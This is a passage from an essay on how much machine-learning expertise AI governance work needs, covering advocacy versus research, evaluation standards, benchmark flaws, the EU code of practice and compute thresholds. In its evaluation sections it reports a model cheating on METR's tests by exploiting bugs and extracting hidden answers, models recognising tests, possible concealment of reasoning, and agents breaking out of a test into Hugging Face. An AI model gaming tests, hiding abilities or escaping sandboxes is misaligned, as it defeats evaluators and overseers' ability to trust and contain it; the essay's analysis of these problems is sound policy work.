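Supporters of technical work have a different objection. They expect political will to rise, and think governments will then discover they have no way to check whether others are keeping an agreement. Finlay (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, comparing AI policy to regulating road safety without crash tests. Segerie doubts that political will can rise fast enough unaided, and he thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. His first point resembles the technical camp's argument about timing, since trust between advocates and ministers also takes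 years to build. His second point is a technical claim that only people who understand those methods can judge.

In Washington, though, votes are the more immediate obstacle. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he considers hard to get at today's level of concern without badly weakening the bill.

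### The research it still wants

Segerie does not want research to stop. His working title for the post was "Political Will, Not Research", but he softened it because some research helps to build political will or put it to use. He shows policymakers a paper on "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations because he considers it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerously misaligned. Building such demonstrations requires hands-on ML skill. He also wants a shared library of safeguards that smaller AI companies could install without developing their own, and building it is engineering work.

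Other items on his list are about turning political will into requirements. Someone has to decide what the EU's AI Office should ask of companies, model the risks well enough to justify those requests, and check the danger thresholds that companies set for themselves. He would also like to know what makes a minister's adviser go from worrying about hacking to worrying about loss of control, which a social scientist is better suited to study than an ML engineer.

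Segerie would raise the ratio to between one and three advocates per researcher, partly because he expects AI to automate research more easily than consensus-building. If the roughly 258 people in Green-Lowe's count were redistributed to three advocates per researcher, about 65 would still be researchers. Perhaps few of them could build the demonstrations Segerie relies on, because the count left out the technical researchers most likely to have that skill.

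## The case for informed generalists with technical advisers

The debate over research and advocacy doesn't settle how much machine learning (ML) an ordinary official or policy analyst needs to know. Some people think that most governance posts need only ML literacy and good advisers, that few need hands-on ML skill, and that the deep expertise a task does need is often in chips, security or biology. They tend to make this case in career advice, and they rely more on testimony, much of it from employers about what they want, than on evidence of results.

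### A little below the surface

Jamie B, a former ML engineer who was briefly a researcher, wrote in a short online post that AI governance work does "not really" require a technical background. In Jamie B's view, governance workers should know how AI companies train, test and release models, how their engineers think, and where those engineers get their news. An online course in machine learning teaches none of that. A few friends who are ML engineers can explain it, and a job at an AI company, technical or not, would teach it more thoroughly.

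Jamie B does want policy people to read enough to understand technical terms in some depth. For example, a few papers on watermarking are enough to learn whether any method of marking AI output is reliable. Jamie B has never tried to watermark anything but has trained models, which may be why the papers seemed easy. Jamie B also acknowledges that many of the post's claims are left unjustified.

Parsons (2026), in *A Career in Technology Policy*, sets a similar standard but comes from the opposite background. He trained in philosophy, did some IT work on the side and joined the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner. He thinks a technology policy adviser needs enough fluency to follow what a cybersecurity practitioner says and ask good follow-up questions, but does not need to be able to build or defend the system.

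Parsons's best example is a study of the automatic licence-plate readers used by a Canadian police force. He and his colleagues first asked how the computer vision worked and what the consequences were if it read only 80–90% of plates correctly. (At that rate, a million scans would include 100,000 to 200,000 misread plates, some of which could match somebody else's car.) They concluded that the police had wrongly assessed the effect on privacy. Parsons says that an ordinary policy adviser could probably have reached the same conclusion, but only if they understood computer vision and Bayesian statistics or had colleagues who did. An organisation with neither may simply believe the vendor. By the replacement test, ML expertise was advisory here, and part of the knowledge that mattered was statistics.

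Miles Brundage, who managed a policy team at OpenAI at the time, objects to the word "non-technical" in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy* (2024). He treats technical ability as a loose cluster of skills that people can learn, including jargon, mathematics, coding and familiarity with ML research. Each has diminishing returns, so someone who starts from nothing gains a lot from the basics. His own team included people trained in law, political science and philosophy as well as computer science.

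Brundage differs from Jamie B about where the most useful knowledge comes from. He puts most weight on an intuitive sense of what current systems can do, which people get by experimenting with many of them. Parsons also recommends some practice, such as testing AI models or working on an IT helpdesk. If Brundage and Parsons are right, reading papers and talking to engineers isn't quite enough for ML literacy, although the extra practice needed is still far less than training a model requires.

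### What employers ask for

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke (2023) interviewed people who hire for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. Every organisation wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals for governments or companies. Such people were scarce because the work requires both judging whether a policy is worth having and working out what particular officials would have to do to carry it out, and few people can do both.

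The research organisations wanted people comfortable with probability and statistics, but they did not require a science or engineering background. For policy development, they wanted applicants to know roughly how modern AI systems work. Think tanks that dealt with governments asked for somewhat more, because their staff might have to learn quickly about a subject such as chip manufacturing. Some employers complained that junior researchers knew too few facts about how companies train advanced models, and also about two subjects outside machine learning, the relevant law and how institutions make decisions.

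These findings are anecdotal. Clarke describes the sample only as "a small number of people", plus two who discussed technical work. The interviews also took place before the British government's team began testing models, so they provide little evidence of what such teams need.

Not all the evidence favours generalists. Clarke found a particular shortage of technical researchers who could handle questions that nobody had yet defined well, such as how good decentralised AI training will get. An organisation can hire a contractor to answer a precise technical question, but when the question is vague, working out what to ask is part of the research, and a generalist may not be able to do that before calling an adviser.

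For its more recent *Survey results* (2025), the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours heard from 38 people running AI safety groups. According to *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, employers had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew about AI. Hands-on ML skill isn't on that list, but employers may need ML engineers badly and still have plenty of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls the information on policy hiring "quite scarce". The available information points towards experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy skills.

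80,000 Hours urges technical people to enter governance, and its *Technical governance* says that many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and that explaining a concept clearly to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier. This claim also helps 80,000 Hours recruit, because it tells hesitant readers that they already know enough. The guide still lists quantitative skills, and usually programming, as requirements for technical governance roles. 80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI* (2024) reports that Washington employers can prize a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning. Someone with either degree is usually well below the research frontier but knows more than the typical generalist.

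### Deep expertise outside machine learning

Some governance work needs specialists in fields other than machine learning. *Techies Wanted*, an essay encouraging people with technical backgrounds to work on AI policy, lists chip design, electrical engineering, cryptography and cloud computing as relevant expertise for mechanisms that monitor or control compute. Information security includes guarding buildings and vetting staff, tasks for which even software engineering is often irrelevant. *AI Governance and Strategy* describes technical people as support for the governance professionals who work on compute, and considers hardware knowledge especially helpful.

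In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. 80,000 Hours uses this as the main cautionary tale in its guide, as evidence that policy needs people who understand the technology. Policy does need them, but the obvious person to warn the drafters was a chip engineer. A tax lawyer used to clients arranging their affairs around thresholds might also have predicted the problem. An ML researcher could have helped with the narrower question of which specifications matter most for training large models.

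The technical help a policy needs also depends on its stage of development. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a "ladder of concreteness" that runs from aims and principles through regulation to standards and requires more technical input along the way. This suggests that generalists can lead at the start and should rely more on specialists later. But an early choice can leave specialists with a task that nobody yet knows how to do, as with China's ban on "negative information".

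### Independence from AI companies

Supporters of generalists can also argue that relying on ML experts biases policy towards industry. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, writes that almost all the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is inside the companies that governments want to regulate. An ML expert in government may therefore have come from one of those companies or hope to join one, and may share the industry's view of which rules are reasonable without meaning to favour it.

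The best evidence on how this could happen is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study of American AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Some interviewees described technical expertise as a way for industry to gain influence. Companies fund government posts for staffers with technical backgrounds. A former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes "the most extreme" forms of regulation less likely, and that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more and can produce more data. Someone at a technical research organisation described how industry figures promote "the builders", who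 supposedly understand AI too well to be afraid of it.

However, most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured AI policy, or bent it to serve private interests over public ones. The staffer's observation also has an innocent explanation. Technical staff may talk legislators out of strict rules because the rules would not work. Wei and colleagues themselves accept that more moderate regulation is sometimes better.

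The study's examples of the "revolving door" between government and industry mostly involve people from politics. Interviewees mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who went to Microsoft, and a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have benefited it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 cases of corporate influence in 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025, most commonly attempts to control the public narrative or to get around existing law. It also describes the revolving door as former policymakers going to work for or advise AI companies. Neither study compares how ML experts and generalists behave in office, so the claim that ML experts are easier to influence remains plausible but untested.

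Research on how the prospect of industry jobs affects other regulators is mixed. According to von Knebel, some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to be strict. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later join industry become friendlier to it in their last year in office.

Consulting advisers doesn't free a generalist from industry influence, because the advisers may have ties to industry themselves. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had 52 members, only four of them ethicists, and critics complained about the weight of industry. Its guidelines omitted proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. An official who cannot check such advice may be easier to mislead than one who has ML skill and an old friend at OpenAI. Wei and colleagues accordingly recommend more technical expertise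 in government and civil society, with independent funding. Concern about independence is a good reason to care who trains and pays the experts, but it gives little reason to want fewer of them.

### Knowing what to ask

People who favour technical staff also reply that a generalist can't consult anyone about a problem she doesn't know exists. Von Knebel warns that regulators who fall behind the technology lose the ability to ask companies critical questions.

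*Techies Wanted* repeats a secondhand anecdote that an influential policymaker did not know that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it. The compute needed for a given model rises roughly in proportion to the amount of text it processes, so fine-tuning a model on 10 million words takes about a millionth of the compute used to train it on 10 trillion.

This matters when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can cheaply remove the safeguards. After learning how little compute fine-tuning takes, the policymaker apparently came to support restrictions on releasing some models' weights. The story is hearsay about an unnamed person, so nobody can check it. The author also claims to know of influential policymakers who did not understand what "open sourcing" meant or did not realise that many AI companies were trying to build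 agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

If the anecdote is true, the policymaker lacked ML literacy, not hands-on skill. An adviser could have supplied the missing fact in one sentence, but she would have had to volunteer it, since the policymaker had no reason to ask. Advisers are therefore much more useful if they read drafts and attend meetings than if they wait to be asked.

Relying on generalists with technical advisers works less well when the problem is new even to specialists. An informed generalist can learn the standard questions to ask about a test, but those questions go out of date as AI systems change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people who can evaluate agents are even scarcer than other AI specialists because agents are so new. It describes the EU's AI Office as probably understaffed and unable to offer competitive pay. An agency staffed mostly by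 generalists would still have to compete with AI companies for these specialists, and would need some of them to run tests as well as give advice.

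## Writing and checking evaluation standards

An evaluation that supports a law involves at least six jobs, and few people could do all of them well. A government might use such an evaluation to find out whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

| Step | In this example | Skill that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Decide to worry about novices and viruses before, say, experts and nerve agents | Security and health policy, with biologists advising |
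| Build the tasks | Write questions or laboratory exercises that stand in for the real work | Virology and test design |
| Elicit the ability | Give the model the prompts, tools and training that a determined misuser would | Hands-on ML skill |
| Score | Grade the answers and check that the grading works | Virology for the answers, software and ML for the system that runs the test |
| Interpret | Work out what the score implies about harm outside the test | Statistics, biology and ML |
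| Set a pass mark | Decide which result would block a release | Political judgement, with technical advice |

In a test of coding or AI research the subject matter is software, so engineers take over most of the biologists' part as well.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers tried to elicit its abilities. They can write better prompts, fine-tune the model, let it work for longer, or build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and check its own work.

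Even the number of attempts a model gets at each question affects its evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI developers report about elicitation with the European Commission's requirements, and it mentions "pass@5" results from tests on weapons of mass destruction. Under pass@5, a model passes a question if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 67% of the time if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.8⁵). The higher figure suits a misuser who can recognise a good answer, while 20% is closer for a novice who can't tell which of five laboratory protocols works. Somebody who understands the threat therefore has to help choose the number of attempts.

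Hands-on ML skill is decisive for elicitation because test results don't show when elicitation was done badly. A weak model and a badly prompted strong one can get the same score. A lawyer with a checklist could confirm that the testers had fine-tuned the model, but not that they had done it well, and an adviser might have to repeat the work to find out. The European Commission asks companies in its code to leave a safety margin for uncertainties, including under-elicitation, but doesn't suggest how large it should be.

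Ordinary software faults distort scores too. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found several such faults in the testing framework when it began large runs of a coding benchmark, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. CAIS checked its setup by reproducing scores OpenAI had reported for one model, and documented its hardware because hardware may affect the results.

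### One model, three scores

In late June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, and could not settle on a score for it.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's time) that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in minutes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

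1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* is a positive number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimate changed enormously depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

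| Treatment of a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A model's success rate can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the testers discard the cheating attempts.

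The spread is much wider for Sol, probably because few of the tasks are long enough to measure a model this strong. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them. The fitted curve then extends far past the longest tasks in the set, and past METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results.

Each of the three rules has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have managed the task without cheating. Counting it as success is reasonable if the worry is hacking, where finding an exploit is the dangerous skill, but a model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the week of work needed to produce it. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are a fair sample, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on hard tasks.

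A regulator who received only the 11.3 hours would judge Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. If the law blocked models above 40 hours, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two. The regulator wouldn't learn that Sol had cheated, which METR counts among the model's undesirable tendencies, along with concealing misbehaviour. She also wouldn't know that METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two careful laboratories might get different results.

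An official with ML literacy could deal with much of this by asking for all three estimates and their intervals. Finding the cheating was harder, because someone had to work out what the model had done and recognise it as an exploit. Any cheating that METR missed would have counted as legitimate success in all three estimates.

METR does not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. Its safety judgement therefore depended partly on the developer's own figures.

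### Tests that reject correct answers

Two audits by OpenAI show how unreliable benchmark scores can be. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking software engineers to remove bad problems from an earlier version, with three engineers checking each problem.

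OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the rest of the benchmark, so the 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had not consistently solved.

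The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. It then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification code. Rising scores therefore reflected exposure to the test as well as skill.

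OpenAI recommended that other developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they may have missed broken tasks among the rest.

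The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the set. Some tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix, which would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

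Although OpenAI has a commercial interest in discrediting tests that its models fail, it published worked examples from the first audit that other engineers can check. Anyone with both figures can subtract 70 from 80.3, but arriving at the 30% took people who could read each test and see which correct answers it would reject. That work was mostly software engineering, a technical skill adjacent to ML. Hands-on ML skill mattered more for finding out what the models had memorised.

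Such flaws could have legal consequences in Europe. Under the European Commission's code, a company may skip outside evaluation of a new model for a particular risk if the model is no more dangerous than an older one it has already assessed. Part of the proof is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A benchmark with many unsolvable tasks could hide an improvement, because both models would score close to the highest achievable score.

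### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is taking a test could hide a dangerous ability or behave unusually well, so the Commission's code requires testers to reduce the risk of deception. METR observed that the model Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but METR doesn't report how much this changed Sol's scores.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since more serious problems would then probably come to light too. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. To rule that out, evaluators would need deeper access to a company's internal systems than pre-release testing normally gives them.

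METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Training a model to stop writing about bad intentions might teach it to hide them. A well-meaning legislator could easily require companies to do the opposite and keep training a model until its reasoning looks harmless. An ML adviser who saw the draft would probably object.

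### Where other skills ran short

Benchmarks have weaknesses that more ML skill would not obviously fix. One is weak construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, with the help of 29 expert reviewers.

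Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about four percentage points, so another model's 84% could easily be luck. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles larger ones.

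The people who designed these benchmarks published at ML conferences, and most presumably had hands-on ML skill. They still left out steps that are routine in psychological testing, which is fairly good evidence that skill in statistics and test design was scarcer. But the reviewers who found the weaknesses were experts in ML and language processing, so teaching test design to ML researchers may work better than replacing them. The review covers articles only up to 2024, and two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two more checks from psychological testing for 56 benchmarks: whether scores agree with those on tests of similar abilities, and whether they diverge from those on tests of different ones.

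Interpreting biology tests takes expertise even further from ML. Models now outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this helps beginners do laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

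Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models may still have helped, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

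The trial depended mostly on laboratory biology and statistics. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups so the staff assessing them couldn't tell which participants had used AI, and an independent statistician handled the randomisation. The ML-related work was lighter and included choosing suitable models, blocking AI tools for the control group and giving everyone four hours of training. The trial's biggest weakness was an overestimate of how many beginners would succeed, which an ML engineer probably wouldn't have prevented, though a larger pilot study might have.

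ML skill would matter more for estimating what a better-equipped novice could do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences. An engineer could have connected the models to specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because models have improved since 2025. But they asked how much ordinary beginners gain from the tools as they are, and elicitation by experts would answer a different question.

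Security engineering was the weak point in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test. A realistic test of hacking gives a model hacking tools and a reason to use them, so however well the tasks are designed, somebody has to make sure the model can't reach anyone's real systems. ML researchers may be best placed to predict that a model will try to get out, but keeping it in takes isolated machines, tight network rules and constant monitoring, which is the ordinary work of security engineers.

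The European Commission's code lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) among its measures against models escaping. Under the code, outside evaluators should also have suitable information security. However, its suggested qualifications for evaluation teams do not include experience in containing a model, so a company's team could meet them without having anyone who has secured a network.

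### Who wrote the European rules

Companies can show that they meet the EU AI Act's evaluation duty by following the Commission's code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission also reports that, after the first draft, the experts received 354 written submissions and held separate workshops for companies that provide models.

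Nine experts led the safety and security work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* suggest that at least five had done technical work on AI, while most of the others came from policy. The two law professors among the code's chairs worked on copyright. Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl led the group responsible for evaluations. Samwald researches AI for science and medicine, Ziosi studies standards for advanced AI, and Zacherl is a systems designer who had helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's team for testing autonomous systems.

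The group included both ML experts and generalists, so we can't tell from its work whether generalists alone would have done worse. A good lawyer could have written the reporting duties, deadlines and exceptions, but the list of elicitation methods and the requirement for a version of the model with the fewest safeguards needed advice from people who knew how testers get misled. Writing this kind of standard therefore seems to need ML experts as advisers.

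Checking compliance takes technical knowledge, because the code mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to the testers. Evaluations must be reproducible, have "internal validity" (roughly, freedom from errors within the test) and "external validity" (relevance outside it), and use techniques that are at least state of the art. That wording keeps the code current as research advances, but an enforcer has to know what the state of the art is. The appendix on evaluations has no rule for scoring a model that cheats.

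Companies have to tell the Commission's AI Office how they elicited and scored each relevant evaluation, and to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model cheated in 10% of its attempts, five random samples would contain no cheating about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but a generalist might see no reason to.

The shortage of evaluators can also weaken the rules on outside evaluation. A company must normally bring in qualified outsiders, but it may go ahead without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

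Outside evaluators need skill, but they also need lawyers to negotiate contracts that keep companies from blocking or delaying their findings. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The European code protects outsiders who study a model after its release by normally barring companies from delaying their findings for more than 30 working days.

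The code also needs revision as testing methods change. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the code's chairs and vice-chairs recommend regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They worry that nobody at the AI Office has the job of following frontier AI developments, and want a unit of people with strong technical records to do it. They also call for many more technical staff.

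Other bodies influence the text but cannot impose it. Under the AI Act, companies can rely on the code until a harmonised European standard replaces it. Bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write those standards. Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff but, as the code's chairs point out, no regulation to enforce. The United States has no federal AI law to make such standards binding. METR (2025) offers a template safety framework that companies can copy freely, with sections on choosing evaluations and on qualified teams. Small technical organisations can shape practice this way if companies choose to use what they write.

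### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the European code, each company sets its own limits by defining measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explaining which are acceptable. It sends this reasoning to the AI Office and may proceed only if the model stays within the acceptable levels. OpenAI applied its own scheme to Sol in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), treating the model as "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risk but not for AI self-improvement, and released it with corresponding safeguards. METR, the outside evaluator, also judged Sol against a threshold that OpenAI had written.

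Measurements cannot settle where to set such a limit. If the biology trial's estimate is right, AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how much damage they could do, and what medicine and research would lose from restricting the models. A government also has to decide whether to act on the central estimate or on the top of the range, about 2.6. Biologists and statisticians can supply both numbers, but they have no special authority to decide how cautious a country should be.

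ML experts can stop a government from setting a limit that nobody can measure. For example, a government could easily write a rule blocking models with a time horizon above 50 hours, but a tester using METR's current tasks couldn't reliably tell whether a model had exceeded that limit. The experts' role here is advisory, and politicians should consult them before announcing a number.

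## Setting and maintaining compute thresholds

Few organisations can test a model as thoroughly as METR tested Sol, so a law has to specify which models deserve the effort. Industry and government mostly agree that the most advanced systems belong in a legal category of their own, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The usual way to identify these systems is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.

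*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives several reasons to base thresholds on training compute. Models of the same type are usually more capable when trained with more compute. Compute is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A threshold near the level of the largest training runs automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also know before training roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve the chips. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that the recitals of the EU AI Act rely on this advance knowledge.

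### Counting the operations

For a language model, two numbers are often enough for a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (in effect, the model's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

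Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Austria's regulator RTR gives the same figure, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That figure is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 38% of the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers prefer.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also describe a second, hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used this method to estimate the cost of reaching the thresholds. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of top speed and costing $2 an hour, then added 50% for bugs and failed runs. Reaching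 10²⁵ would cost about $10 million, and 10²⁶ about $104 million. The European Commission's estimate for 10²⁵ is higher, at tens of millions of euros.

Beginners can easily misapply the hardware method. The H100's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes a shortcut that training generally can't use, so Clark halves it. He says "you just have to know" this, because the datasheet doesn't contain enough information to work it out.

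Journalists make a simpler mistake when they confuse a total number of operations with a speed, and ML literacy is enough to catch it. Fortune (2023) described the European threshold as 10 trillion trillion operations *per second*, but the legal threshold is a total for the whole training run, however long it takes. Reaching the speed Fortune described would take about five billion H100s.

### The thresholds in law

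| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute | Law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Commission will usually treat it as a general-purpose model | In use since 2025; not binding on companies |
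| European Commission guidelines on modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | The company that modified the model takes on a provider's duties | In use since 2025; not binding on companies |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
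| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, with more for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue above $500 million a year | Safety and reporting duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The 10²⁶ in President Biden's order survives in both state laws and in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

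In Europe, a model can fall into the strictest category for reasons other than compute. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that, under Article 51, a model can also qualify if technical tests show "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. A long annex lists the criteria for designation, and only one of them concerns compute. Another, which Fortune mentions, is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

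*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies these rules to a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption, but the Commission could still designate ESM3. Biden's separate limit for biological models was a tenth of ESM3's total. Proposing that limit must have taken knowledge of biology as well as ML, because it required realising that a biology model could be dangerous at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot.

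### Calculation and bargaining

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. Rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT were among the most heavily lobbied topics in the talks, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the result as a mixture of ideas from several EU institutions.

TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reports that the Commission later said it had wanted to capture the leading models of the day, but that lawmakers had not considered whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would be among them. It is hard to set a threshold for the leading models without considering which models those are. Hacker (2023), a law professor, was among those who immediately compared the threshold with specific models. He called it too high because he knew of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini,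 and perhaps one or two other models above it.

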